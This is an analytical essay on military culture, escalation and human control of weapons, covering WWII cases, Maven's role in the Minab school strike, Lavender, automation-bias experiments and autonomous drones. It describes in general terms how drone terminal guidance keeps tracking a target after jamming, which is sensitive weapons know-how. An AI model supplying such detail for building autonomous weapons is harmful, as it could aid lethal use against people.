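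The Royal Navy believed in battleships and looked down on submarines as the weapon of weaker powers. It trained its submarine crews to gather intelligence and, when they were lucky, to attack warships. Their first serious accident came on 10 September 1939, when the *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*. In December the *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The submarine could easily have fired from underwater, but it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search. A German aircraft then chased the submarine off.

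The *Salmon*'s captain explained that his orders had stressed strict obedience to international law. Lemp's orders had too, so training is a plausible explanation for why the two men acted differently. But two captains are weak evidence for a theory about navies, and by December every submariner knew from the *Athenia* how serious the consequences of such a mistake could be.

Legro's theory fits events after the *Athenia* sank less well. It implies that a country whose navy despised this kind of warfare would excuse the incident. Britain instead declared the sinking intentional and introduced defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the treaty. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for restrictions on their attacks to be lifted. On 22 September a German naval staff paper suggested quietly letting captains sink darkened ships near Britain, provided the captains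 logged that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, while Britain did not do the same to German ships until the spring of 1940.

### The raids on London and Berlin

No treaty restricted bombing, but at the start of the Second World War Britain and Germany agreed not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. Four days later, the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had panicked during the battle for France, or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own. Germany did not retaliate in kind.

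Legro attributes this restraint to the Luftwaffe, the German air force, which saw its main tasks as defeating enemy aircraft and helping the army. The air force required even its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them less useful for long-range attacks on cities.

On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and hit the capital, which Hitler had forbidden. They did little damage, and Hitler sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. Legro thinks Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake, because a deliberate first attack on London would have been much larger. Churchill had already asked in July for the ability to bomb Berlin by 1 September, in case Germany attacked London. Legro also mentions a claim that Britain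 knew of Hitler's order from intercepted messages. The source is an uncorroborated interview by the writer David Irving. In 2000 a London judge ruled that Irving had deliberately distorted historical evidence.

The RAF had built its identity on bombing an enemy's homeland. Hugh Trenchard, its head for most of the 1920s, claimed that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to one. He kept officers who agreed with him, and the colleges founded in his time taught his doctrine to their successors. In September 1939 Churchill still doubted that aircraft would change the essentials of war, but by July 1940 he could see no way to win without a devastating attack on Germany by heavy bombers. Legro thinks the RAF did much to change his mind. Its leaders had lobbied for bombing Germany, its intelligence staff had exaggerated the effect on German morale, and it had few other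 plans to offer him.

But between those two dates Britain had also lost France, its main ally, and much of its army's equipment. It had few other ways to hurt Germany. Legro replies that the bombers could have concentrated on the German invasion fleet or helped in the war at sea. That is a fair point about strategy, but a prime minister whose capital has just been bombed also has political reasons to bomb the enemy's.

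The German side of the comparison has problems too. Hitler still hoped Britain would make peace, which gave him a reason for restraint unrelated to the Luftwaffe's culture. The Luftwaffe had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, although historians dispute whether those counted as defended cities. On 7 September, less than two weeks after the first raid on Berlin, it began bombing London heavily. Its culture may have delayed escalation, but only by a few months.

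### Gas at Bari

In 1939 Britain and Germany repeated a 1925 treaty pledge not to use gas first. Both had stocks of gas and plans for using it, and experts on both sides expected it to work best in a surprise attack, so each side had reason to fear that the other would strike first. But neither army liked gas. British officers remembered from the First World War that it complicated the battlefield and let civilian chemists interfere in military business. The RAF could have dropped it on cities, but didn't want it to take up space that could carry explosives and incendiaries. German generals had accepted gas in 1915 on the promise that it would break the stalemate in the trenches, and it had not. By 1939 they planned to win with fast armoured attacks, which gas would slow down.

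In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour of Bari in southern Italy. One bomb hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The chemical spread through the harbour, where many sailors were swimming, and a cloud drifted over the town. About 1,000 people died at Bari, many of them from the gas. The Allies imposed strict censorship and allowed doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When they saw that the secret would come out, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first.

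Legro contrasts this secrecy with Churchill's response to the bombs on London, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The Allies knew that the gas at Bari was their own, so they had no German gas attack to avenge. They also had a practical reason to hide the gas, since Germany might have concluded that the Allies were about to use it and decided to strike first.

His other examples are more persuasive. During the invasion of Poland in 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed several Germans with mustard gas. The German command assumed, correctly but without much evidence, that Poland's leaders had not ordered the attack. The foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Franz Halder prevented this. In the summer of 1941, German units in the Soviet Union reported five gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors conceded only that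 the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied gas store, and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

Fear of retaliation is the obvious rival explanation, and it appears throughout Legro's own documents. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore good evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India, where defences were poor. When Churchill promised Stalin to retaliate against any German gas attack on the Soviet Union, his military chiefs feared the promise would start a gas war. Japan used gas on Chinese troops, and Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, both against people who could not retaliate in kind. Britain and Germany, by contrast, could each have done terrible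 damage to the other's cities.

Legro answers that the British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. But by then they also had to consider the danger to London and to the Allied armies in Normandy. When Churchill asked that July about using gas on Germany, his planners warned that it could provoke retaliation and interfere with the Allied advance.

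The British army's dislike of gas also had limits. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas on the landing beaches, even if Germany had not used it first. Churchill agreed, and the RAF prepared aircraft to spray it. Culture probably helps explain why officers dismissed small incidents so readily, but fear of retaliation better explains why the ban lasted six years.

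### Legro's seven cases

In Legro's table of results, "yes" under a theory means that the theory predicts an accident or unintended escalation, and "yes" in the last column means that one occurred.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Organisational culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines: the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
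| British submarines: the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarines: the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| British use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture matches all seven outcomes, traditional organisation theory matches three, and friction and the security dilemma match two each. The chance of getting all seven right by tossing a coin is 1 in 128, but that figure assumes that the cases are independent and the predictions were made in advance. These cases come from two countries in one war, and Legro knew how each had ended.

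He also decided what each rival theory predicted. In his table, friction predicts no accident with the *Athenia*, although he writes that friction is difficult to refute because accidents are always more likely in moments of tension. Traditional organisation theory has a "yes" in every row, meaning it always predicts that something will go wrong, so it can be right only when something does. The *Oxley* is an odd case to include, because a submarine that sinks a warship by mistake has not broken any limit.

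Legro argued that historians can establish a service's culture from its planning papers, exercises, letters and memoirs, separately from what it later did. This is a sensible safeguard against fitting the theory to the facts, but it works best when a service has one clear set of beliefs, and some of the services he studied had several. The German navy was attached to battleships as well as submarines, and the historian Williamson Murray argues, against Legro, that the Luftwaffe did take long-range bombing seriously. In *Culture Clash*, a critical review of cultural theories in security studies, Desch allows that these theories may usefully supplement realist ones, which explain what states do by power and threats. Legro's evidence supports about that much. It makes a good case that culture influenced how governments interpreted incidents, but doesn't establish that culture usually outweighed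 need or fear.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States is a test case outside the original seven. About four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Yet the United States had entered World War I in 1917 largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. It had also signed the treaties of 1930 and 1936, whose rules on submarines were to last "in perpetuity" (*Joel Ira Holwitt on "Execute Against Japan"*, 2009).

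The order is easy to mistake for an angry reaction to Pearl Harbor. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, found that Stark and his chief planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, had been moving towards it for a year. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of the book by the historian Richard Frank, sets out the steps:

- December 1940: a new war plan allowed two fleet commanders to close areas of the sea to merchant ships and capture any that entered, though not to sink them.
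- February 1941: Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas, which made it a target.
- September 1941: Stark and Turner decided to lift the restrictions as soon as war began, without waiting for Japan to break the law.
- 27 November 1941: Stark told Hart that he would receive permission immediately when war broke out.

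Historians disagree about who acted first. Holwitt concludes that Hart issued his own order more than three hours before Stark's, which would mean a fleet commander reversed national policy on his own. Frank examined the message form and the fleet's war diary and found that Hart sent the order after Stark's permission arrived.

They also disagree about whether any civilian approved. Holwitt found no document in which Stark or Turner discussed the order with the navy secretary or President Roosevelt, and he concludes that they violated civilian control of the military. Wisecup (2010), in a review of *Execute Against Japan*, writes that Stark knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the question. But Stark met Roosevelt briefly before sending the order, and Holland, in *The US Decision to Conduct Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, thinks he may have mentioned it then.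 Frank hesitates to rule this out, because Roosevelt followed even small naval matters closely and liked to keep his decisions deniable.

The order fits Legro's theory poorly, whoever authorised it. Legro himself says the US Navy neglected the submarine between the wars. Submarine crews had trained to attack fast, heavily armed warships, and Wisecup notes that many captains thought other navies could hunt them as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Richard Voge, who commanded a submarine before the war, called the order "as startling as the Japanese attack". A navy with these habits should have been slow to break the limit, but it did so within hours.

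Legro could reply that his article concerns accidents, whereas Stark's order was deliberate. He could also point to the planners' beliefs instead of the crews'. According to the Naval Submarine League, Thomas Hart argued in 1919, when he headed the Navy's submarine section, that the fastest way to defeat Japan was to cut its sea trade. Hart commanded the Asiatic Fleet in 1941. But a theory becomes very hard to refute if its supporters can choose whose culture counts after they know the result.

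Military necessity explains the US order to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan at least as well as culture does. The historian Samuel Flagg Bemis, quoted in Morgan's (2016) review of *Execute Against Japan*, observed that Japan depended on imported oil and food, and that at the start of the war only submarines could take the naval war across the Pacific. The treaty rules were also impractical for any submarine. They required it to surface before an attack, when one gun on a merchant ship could sink it, and it had little room for rescued crews. Hyman Rickover, who later ran the US Navy's reactor programme, predicted as a young officer in 1935 that navies would ignore the rules for this reason. Germany, Britain and the United States had very different ideas about submarines, but all three had abandoned the rules by the end of 1941.

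The crews' training slowed the American campaign, as did unreliable torpedoes. By the end of 1942, US submarines had sunk only 180 ships. The Navy replaced cautious captains, worked out new tactics and, by October 1943, had mostly fixed the torpedoes. By the time Japan surrendered, US submarines had sunk 1,113 merchant ships, and Japan was desperately short of oil and food. A military culture can evidently change within two years when the orders are clear and the need is great.

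The Navy never replaced the old limit with a new one. Its official instructions, reissued in 1944, still required captains to obey the 1930 treaty. One captain, Slade Cutter, was disgusted after sinking three fishing boats in three days, and asked the admiral commanding the Pacific submarines what to do about such boats. The admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide. Cutter left them alone after that, but some other captains went on sinking them.

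In January 1943 Dudley Morton, who became the submarine force's most admired captain, had his crew fire on survivors and lifeboats from a Japanese transport he had sunk. Morton thought they were all enemy soldiers, but many were Indian prisoners of war. The Navy did not censure him. Holwitt considers the massacre a direct consequence of permitting unrestricted warfare without defining its limits.

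### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite as a success the 1995 ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed to the ban in Vienna before any army had used such weapons widely, and more than 100 countries have since joined it. If Legro is right, this ban should have been easy to agree on, because no service had made blinding people part of its identity.

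Few officers had much reason to miss blinding lasers after a treaty banned them. Fog, smoke and dust weaken a laser beam, and goggles can block it if the wearer knows the wavelength. A soldier who can see an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Many soldiers also dreaded blindness more than other wounds, and American veterans' groups supported a ban. Armed forces wanted lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, but the treaty left those legal, even if they blind someone by accident. It also allowed dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily, and American troops later used them at checkpoints in Iraq.

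Some armed forces, however, wanted blinding lasers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage optical sights and the eyes of anyone looking through them. In 1995 a Chinese state firm was offering a portable laser for sale and advertising that it could injure eyes. The Pentagon resisted a ban for years and changed its policy only that September, under pressure from members of Congress, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. It cancelled the rifle-mounted laser a month later.

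Low demand for blinding lasers probably made the ban easy enough for governments to accept, but they very likely would not have adopted it without the campaign. The case is not a good test of culture alone, because the lasers were unfamiliar to most services and not very useful, and either fact could explain why officers gave them up.

One incident soon afterwards does resemble Legro's cases. In April 1997, a US Navy officer and a Canadian pilot suffered eye injuries after flying near a Russian merchant ship that they suspected of spying off the coast of Washington state. The Pentagon accepted that a laser had probably injured the American, but said it could not show that the laser was on the ship. The US military did not revive its blinding lasers in response. We would expect this reaction from officers who did not want the weapon, although the US government also had diplomatic reasons not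 to quarrel with Russia.

Autonomous weapons have far more military supporters than blinding lasers ever had. In this respect they are more like landmines, which many armies valued. Several European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines, regaining the right to use them.

### Autonomous weapons after an ambiguous incident

A doctor can recognise a mustard burn, but establishing whether a person chose a drone's target is much harder. Investigators of the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had to infer the software's role from a damaged computer. The victims of such an attack may be unable to tell whether the enemy has given up human control, an operator made a mistake or a machine malfunctioned. Officers' beliefs could therefore influence their government's interpretation of the incident even more than they did in 1940.

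The limit on autonomous weapons is also weaker than the limit on gas was. Britain and Germany had promised each other not to use gas, but no treaty requires a person to approve each attack, and neither does Directive 3000.09. Fear of retaliation would probably protect human control less than it protected the limit on gas. An army that lets software choose its targets doesn't expose its own cities to an obvious new danger, and its enemy could not easily verify whether it had stopped.

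Suppose that a drone kills American troops, and the wreckage suggests that no person approved the attack. Legro's theory predicts different reactions from each service:

- **Air Force:** Pilots would be inclined to blame a malfunction and to argue for keeping people in charge of air combat. They might more readily accept drones that choose targets when their radio links fail, as long as a pilot still leads the formation.
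- **Navy:** Sailors have used automatic defences for decades, so the Navy would probably ask for more of them without thinking that it had crossed a line. Its strike pilots would have reason to be more cautious about machines that hunt for targets by themselves.
- **Army:** Its branches would disagree. Air-defence crews already work with automatic modes, while infantry officers such as Ramos distrust machines that have to tell fighters from civilians. The autonomous units that the Army's acting secretary has ordered would strengthen the first group.
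- **Autonomous Warfare Command:** If it takes shape as planned, its officers would be the most likely to conclude that the enemy had abandoned human control and that the United States should do so too. They would also have the weapons and the plans ready, and the president would probably turn to them for expert advice.

These predictions are tentative, and the submariners of 1941 are a good reason not to trust them too far, but they can be checked. If Air Force pilots demanded fully autonomous fighters after such an incident, or officers in the new command insisted that it was a malfunction, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Ukraine, which created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, would be a poor place to test it, because Russian jamming and the shortage of soldiers already give its drone officers strong reasons to ask for more autonomy, even without an incident.

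Legro advised governments to have outsiders, probably civilian experts with authority from top leaders, review the military's war plans. Political leaders make the final decision on using force, but they choose among options that officers have prepared, as Churchill did in 1940. Senior Pentagon officials review individual weapons, but their reviews don't cover whether a commander whose radio links fail will have any plan except to let the machines choose targets.

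Legro expected such reviewers to have a hard time. Civilian appointees who spend four years in Washington sometimes struggle to get officers to follow explicit orders, let alone change their beliefs. Stark avoided asking the State Department because he knew what its answer would be. An outside reviewer might have stopped him from planning to break a treaty, but might also have prevented a campaign that did much to defeat Japan.

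## How fast machines make the human operator the slowest part

Requiring a person to approve each attack slows down a weapon. This delay mattered little when armies needed hours to find a target. Sensors and software now find targets faster than people can check them, so the delay is easier to notice and militaries are tempted to shorten the check.

Suppose a headquarters takes four hours to find a target and plan the attack, and an officer then takes 30 minutes to check the result. The check is 11% of the total time. Then new software cuts the finding and planning to four minutes. The check still takes 30 minutes, but it is now 88% of the total. Cutting it to one minute would have saved about 11% of the total time before the new software, but would now save 85%. Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining slow parts determine most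 of the total time.

People who only wanted a faster weapon can therefore come to want the human operator removed, and each improvement to the rest of the system strengthens their case. Some builders openly favor reducing the operator's role. Sankaet Pathak runs Foundation, a San Francisco company that makes armed humanoid robots. According to Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* (2026), he would do this where speed matters most, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives.

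### 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team approving 1,000 targets one at a time over those 24 hours, without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each. With 20 teams working in parallel, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target.

| Approval teams working round the clock | Time per target, 1,000 targets a day | Time per target, 5,000 targets a day |
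|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

These figures are illustrations, not measured review times. The Pentagon has not published how many people approved the strikes or how long they took, and its staff must have prepared many of the targets before the first day.

Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on what the check involves. An officer can read the label on a target in 20 seconds. Comparing a new satellite image with an old one might take ten minutes, and asking another agency what it knows about a building might take two hours. If every target needs two hours, 20 teams can clear 240 a day. A commander who wants 1,000 must find 64 more teams, accept fewer targets or cut each check to 29 minutes, which is the only option whose drawbacks nobody will notice that day.

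Approval becomes a formality when the officer has less time than it takes to discover a mistake. The officer can still say no, but will rarely find a reason to. A legal minimum review time doesn't help much if it is too short. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds for autonomous weapons, at which one officer working around the clock could approve 17,280 attacks a day. That is more than the 13,000 targets that O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports were struck in the first month of the Iran war.

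The software also frees people who could do the checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven targeting software performed about as well as a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. An army could assign 200 of the people it saved to checking and still use far fewer people than before. A shortage of checkers therefore results at least partly from staffing decisions.

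### Patriot batteries in 2003

Crews of Patriot air-defence batteries may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on the screen is a missile, so extra staff would not have helped them during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed. On 2 April, a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

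*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid gave a wrong answer, and the organisation's established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. The crews also had little reason to assume that a target was hostile, because almost everything in the sky was friendly. A Pentagon advisory panel later counted about 41,000 allied flights during the main fighting, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged.

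*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. The crew's legal authority to refuse makes little difference if they don't understand the machine well enough to doubt it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot and similar weapons for the US Army for more than 35 years, but the lesson also applies to much newer systems.

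Crews had to act quickly because Iraq was firing missiles at Kuwait, and a crew that hesitated could have died. But the Army was responsible for its default settings and for how well it trained the crews.

### Lavender in Gaza

Crews defending against a missile have only seconds to decide because it is already on its way. The Israeli army had more choice over how long to spend assessing the people it targeted in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Its Lavender system used AI to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that officers had approved Lavender's suggestions with hardly any review.

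The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with such systems, according to The Washington Times (2024). One said human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target. Two said that in the first weeks they had permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. Fortune (2024) notes that the army had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

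The army disputes this account. According to The Conversation, it says its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also describes its systems as tools for managing intelligence, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes it as rejecting "outright" the claim that they served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the story of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

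A tired officer could finish an examination in 20 seconds even if a rule requires it to be independent, so both sides' accounts could be true. Records of how long each file stayed open would settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

If the account of 20-second reviews is right, the pace of the fighting probably did not force analysts to work that fast. +972 reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. At 30 minutes each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed them all in a little over three weeks. Qualified analysts were no doubt scarce, and a man's location can change within the hour. But analysts could have checked whether he belonged to Hamas before anyone went looking for him, because membership does not change that quickly.

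RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews came from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. The political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz go further and argue that such systems exist to produce more targets rather than to select them more precisely. The reported facts fit their view, but after the worst attack in Israel's history, the army also had military reasons to want many targets quickly.

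### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System grew out of the project that Google left in 2018. Its software, made by Palantir, now combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and drone video, and presents possible targets to commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A person checking the software's work would therefore rely partly on material that the software had produced.

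On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but by 2017 it was walled off and had separate entrances. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base.

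The fullest account of the causes is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of failures:

- The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to that database.
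- The White House's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise targets. Maven condensed much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.
- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain why.
- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

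The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so these points are based on what unnamed officials told reporters. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

People disagree most about how much to blame the software. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied the stale data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says humans kept the final authority. All of this is compatible with the investigators' account, in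 which people entered a wrong record, software passed it on quickly, and other people trusted the result.

The legal question is also open. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). That doesn't mean they knew it was a school. The crime it named was launching an indiscriminate attack, and it mainly faulted the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify the target.

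More time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to check evidence outside the database. An officer who spent an hour rereading the database would have found the same wrong label. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, so 29 minutes with recent pictures would probably have been enough to catch the mistake. Reviewers of civilian harm used to do this kind of checking, although the officials could not say whether reviewers would have raised questions about Minab.

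### Experiments on automation bias

The staff who expected Maven to notice stale data may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. To find out who is prone to it, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with either ten or seven seconds to look at each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the original choice or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

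Participants in the experiment changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of a change was about 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the machine. Participants also changed more answers in the harder rounds, which is a bad sign for wartime use. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often sensible, and the experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on a machine than of who relies on it too much.

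In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where a careful participant could work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%. The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's record, switching nearly twice as often when it had finished its testing.

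This is the best evidence that soldiers don't have to approve whatever an AI recommends, and it counts against the bottleneck argument. Training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task from the start. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the comparison group. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it appears to include people who had already given the same answer as the AI and so had nothing to change.

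Excessive distrust of machines can kill people too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

Two features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to Maven or Lavender. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer who works through a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The test also measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the Central Command staff made the second kind of error.

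Better software may make such errors more common. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whose review of earlier research Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has good reason to skim the next one. So as the machine improves, the officer's check seems less worth the delay and also catches a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

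### Drones that lose their link

Jamming makes human control harder to maintain even when speed doesn't matter. A pilot in Ukraine normally steers an attack drone by watching its video over a radio link. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends, so the pilot often loses control just before impact.

Ukrainian engineers responded with terminal guidance. While the picture is still clear, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports that Ukrainian start-ups have also developed drones that fly in coordinated swarms.

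In this design a person still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack after the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull up alongside. If the jamming begins 40 kilometres from the target, the drone has to fly alone for 24 minutes. By then the vehicle may have moved, and the drone would have to search for another target. Russian jamming can thus gradually push Ukraine from using drones that complete an attack on a target chosen by a person to using drones that choose their own targets.

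Published estimates of how well such drones work are rough, and many come from people who sell them. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced. Their use has grown since, and Ukraine's defence ministry recommended most of the guidance modules it tested in September 2026.

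Finding a target without a pilot is much harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same report says Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers doing the same job got 84% right. The 60% figure is at least that old, so newer versions of Maven may do better.

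Both armies also get around jamming with drones that unwind a hair-thin optical fibre behind them and send video through it, which keeps the pilot in control until the end of the flight. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it cannot replace radio everywhere. But its success shows that autonomy is only one solution to jamming.

Ukraine's main efforts on the ground in 2026 have focused more on supply and defence than on attack. Its points scheme, for example, encourages vehicles and gun turrets. Foreign firms are more ambitious. Foundation says it has tested its humanoid robots in Ukraine and holds a $24 million Pentagon contract.

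### Who sets the pace

The enemy imposes the pressure when a Patriot crew faces an incoming missile or Russian jamming cuts a Ukrainian drone pilot's link. In Iran, the United States mostly set its own deadline. It had a military reason, since Pentagon officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and missile launchers that survive the first hours may move or fire. But the building in Minab had stood in the same place for years. Waiting until the second day to strike it would have hurt the campaign very little, and the same must be true of many other fixed targets on the list.

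Some commanders and officials seem to have valued the pace for its own sake. Duncan writes that the military boasted of how much AI had increased the pace of its strikes. In January, before the war with Iran, Hegseth had called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not prove them right. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

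The Pentagon cut the staff who checked for mistakes while it was buying software to find more targets. Officials who saw speed purely as a means to victory would have had good reason to protect those checks, because they stop a fast system from repeating a mistake 1,000 times. Still, hitting targets quickly may have saved American lives, and a slower campaign might have gone worse. Feldstein is also criticizing the campaign in hindsight.

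It could have used the software to speed up the checks too. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get such features because they don't often request them.

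## How rules on human control are loosened

A government that finds the human check too slow could repeal the rule requiring it, but it would then have to defend the decision in public. It can also keep the rule and change what crews do every day, how the rule's words are interpreted, who may grant exceptions, how long reviewers may take or how many reviewers there are. American officials did most of these things in 2025 and 2026, sometimes for good reasons. Russia and China publish less of their policy on autonomous weapons than the United States does, so it is much harder to tell whether they are doing the same.

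### What air defence made normal

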